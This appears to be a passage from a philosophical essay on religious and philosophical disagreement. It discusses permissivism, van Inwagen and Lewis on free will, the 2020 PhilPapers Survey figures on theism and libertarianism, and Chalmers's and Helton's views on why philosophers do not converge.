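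De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, answers that a belief produced by a pill would be isolated from the rest of a person's life, whereas religious beliefs have many sources, including parents and friends, and are closely connected with a person's other beliefs. This difference is real, but someone can also acquire a whole set of connected beliefs by accident. De Cruz herself quotes the medieval Muslim philosopher al-Ghazali, who began to question his inherited beliefs when he noticed that Christian children grew up to be Christians, Jewish children to be Jews, and Muslim children to be Muslims.

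Miriam Schoenfield has a better answer to the coin objection. Two people may assess the same evidence by different standards, and more than one set of standards may be reasonable. The brother, for example, may care more about a theory's simplicity, and his sister more about how much it explains. By her own standards, her judgement is more likely to be right than a coin is, so she has no reason to toss one. The same could be true of van Inwagen and Lewis. One was surer that we can do only what the past and the laws of nature allow, and the other was surer that people are often able to do what they don't do.

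Schoenfield's answer helps Jackson less, because Jackson also thinks that a single person can have more than one rational option. If the sister's own standards permit both belief and disbelief, she cannot say that they favour the one she has. Jackson replies in part that most people could not adopt or give up belief in God without changing their view of the world as a whole.

Her main example is van Inwagen himself, who became a Christian as an adult. In his essay *Quam Dilecta* (1994), he recalls picturing the whole physical universe. It had once seemed obvious to him that the universe needed nothing else in order to exist. Later it seemed obvious that it depended on something quite different from itself. For a while he could switch between the two views at will, as one can see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit.

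This is an interesting description of being undecided, but it does not show that both ways of seeing the universe were rational. The drawing looks like both animals, whereas the universe either depends on something else or it doesn't. A person who can see the universe either way at will seems to have a good reason not to rely on how it looks.

### Something less than belief

Some philosophers accept that disagreement makes it irrational to believe most philosophical theories, but think we can still defend them sincerely. Sanford Goldberg suggests that we can "speculate" that a theory is true, which means thinking it more likely than any of its rivals but not likely enough to believe. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.4 in libertarianism, 0.35 in compatibilism and 0.25 in the view that nobody has free will. She can favour libertarianism over either of the other views even though she thinks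 it is probably false.

Helen Beebee suggests that philosophers should aim to find out which positions can survive careful examination. She also suggests that they can accept one of these positions without believing it, much as an agnostic can pray on the assumption that God exists. A libertarian could then work out what follows from her theory and try to answer objections to it, while admitting that Lewis's theory may survive examination just as well.

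Zach Barnett thinks a philosopher's view can be whatever she would believe if she set aside the fact that others disagree. He imagines a team of five people who answer a logic question by majority vote. One member works out an answer, then hears a more reliable teammate vote the other way. She should probably believe her teammate, but the team may still do better if she votes for her own answer. If each member is right 60% of the time and they vote independently, the majority will be right about 68% of the time, compared with 60% if everyone copies the first person to vote.

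This is a good reason for philosophers not to defer to one another when they write books and articles. If Lewis had adopted van Inwagen's view out of modesty, nobody would have worked out his reply to the Consequence Argument. But most people who believe in God are not taking part in a research project. A woman who prays for her sick daughter is unlikely to be satisfied with the thought that she would be a theist if she ignored all the atheists. Van Inwagen was not satisfied with anything weaker than belief either. He said that he believed in incompatibilism and was confident he was right.

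### What philosophers believe

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world, about 23% of the 7,685 invited. It followed a smaller survey in 2009 and appears to be the latest in the series. The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each view. Its last two columns compare only leading departments, about a hundred in each year.

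| View | Everyone, 2020 | Leading departments, 2009 | Leading departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theism | 18.9 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Atheism | 66.9 | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| Compatibilism | 59.2 | 59.1 | 62.8 |
| Libertarianism | 18.8 | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| No free will | 11.2 | 12.2 | 10.0 |

Theism and libertarianism look more popular in 2020 only because the survey reached many more departments. Both became slightly less common in the leading departments. Among people who answered both surveys, the share of libertarians stayed at 12.2%, and the share of theists rose from 10.1% to 10.7%.

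Theists were much more likely than atheists to be libertarians. The correlation between the two views was 0.45 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one). This could be because theists need free will to explain why God allows evil, or because both beliefs appeal to people who doubt that science can explain everything. Either way, a theist should not treat the number of libertarians as separate support for her general outlook, because many libertarians are also theists.

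These figures may not represent philosophers as a whole, because people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Bourget and Chalmers found that adjusting for gender and area of specialisation barely changed the share of theists, but they could not tell whether theists were more or less willing than atheists to take part. The survey also covered mostly philosophers in the English-speaking tradition.

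The survey also included a question about permissivism. About 70% of those who answered it accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% rejected it. A philosopher who thinks we should move towards the views of our equals might therefore have to move towards permissivism. But the question was about two people, so the result does not support Jackson's claim that one person can have several rational options.

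A survey of this kind can show that many informed people hold a view, which is some reason to think that the view is not simply foolish. It cannot establish who is rational, because it does not show how these people reached their view or whether they would have been just as confident of the opposite view if their teachers had held it.

### Why are most philosophers of religion theists?

Among philosophers who chose between theism and atheism in 2020, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion chose theism, compared with 17% of the others. A theist might say that the people who know the arguments best find them convincing, while an atheist might say that religious people are more likely to choose the subject. Atheists who start out in the subject may also lose interest once they decide that there is no God. All three explanations could be partly true. Researchers would have to follow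 students from before they specialised, and record when their beliefs changed, to find out how much each explanation contributes.

Most philosophers say that there is no God, but most of those who specialise in the question say that there is one. An ordinary believer who wants to defer to the experts therefore has to decide which group to defer to.

De Cruz asked philosophers of religion how they came to specialise in the subject, what they believed, and whether their beliefs had changed. She concluded that influences such as upbringing definitely affect their philosophical views. She answers "a tentative yes" to the question of whether this should worry us. She thinks her survey probably underestimates the effect, because people do not notice everything that influences them and philosophers like to think they follow arguments.

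She also reports a 2016 study in which she and Johan De Smedt found that atheist philosophers rated arguments against God's existence more highly than theists did. In the same year, Kevin Tobia found that theists reacted more favourably to arguments for God. We should expect differences like these even if neither side is biased. A person who finds an argument for God convincing is more likely to become a theist, and an atheist, unlike a theist, has to doubt at least one premise of any valid argument for God. Researchers would have better evidence of bias if philosophers judged the same reasoning differently when only its conclusion changed.

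Experiments have found that irrelevant factors can influence philosophers' judgments. The 2020 survey included questions on whether one should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether one should push a man off a bridge to stop it. Either about 78% or about 89% of respondents would divert the trolley, depending on which question came first. Bourget and Chalmers found no such order effect between the question about God and the one about why the universe is suited to life.

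Parents and teachers may influence atheists' beliefs too. De Cruz cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a distinction about meaning that most Harvard students rejected. Learning about such an influence need not make a belief irrational, but it is a reason to check the belief. De Cruz imagines a voter who finds out that somebody has deliberately fed her false stories about immigrants. She can look for better sources. A philosopher who suspects that her upbringing shaped her belief about God can reexamine the arguments, though her upbringing may also affect how convincing she finds them.

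### Why philosophers do not converge

David Chalmers, one of the survey's editors, argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that philosophers have come to agree on the big questions far less than scientists and mathematicians have. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 unsolved problems. By the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

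Chalmers thinks disagreement in philosophy persists mainly because philosophers can usually deny a premise of an unwelcome argument without making their own position too implausible. A mathematician who denied an axiom, or a chemist who denied a well-confirmed observation, would end up with a much less plausible position. Arguments in philosophy therefore tend to produce more sophisticated disagreement rather than agreement. For example, compatibilists learned from van Inwagen what they had to say about the past and the laws of nature, but they remained compatibilists.

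If Chalmers is right, continuing disagreement among philosophers is only weak evidence that any of them is careless or biased, since we would expect them to disagree anyway. He does allow that there has been major convergence towards atheism over the last two centuries. That convergence is progress only if atheism is true, so a theist can consistently regard it as a step backwards.

Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, doubts that philosophers should hope to agree. She imagines two large communities of philosophers, each many centuries old. In one, almost everybody agrees about the central questions and argues only over details. For example, nearly all are compatibilists but disagree about why compatibilism is true. In the other, philosophers keep defending every possible position, and no agreement lasts. Helton thinks that something must have gone wrong in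 the first community, whereas the second might be doing as well as philosophers can.

Many people will share Helton's suspicion of the first community, but perhaps only because they imagine its members are dogmatic or afraid to dissent. Helton considers such explanations and rejects them. Still, mathematicians all agree that there are infinitely many primes, and we do not suspect them of dogmatism for it. If the first community had found an argument for compatibilism as good as Euclid's proof, its agreement would be an achievement.

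Chalmers distinguishes what a community knows from what its members know. He thinks that as long as experts seriously disagree about free will or God, philosophers as a group cannot know the answer, but an individual philosopher might. He says that he would still know he was conscious even if any number of his colleagues denied it. Most philosophical beliefs are less secure than that, including van Inwagen's belief that Alice cannot leave her prison and Lewis's belief that she might be able to.
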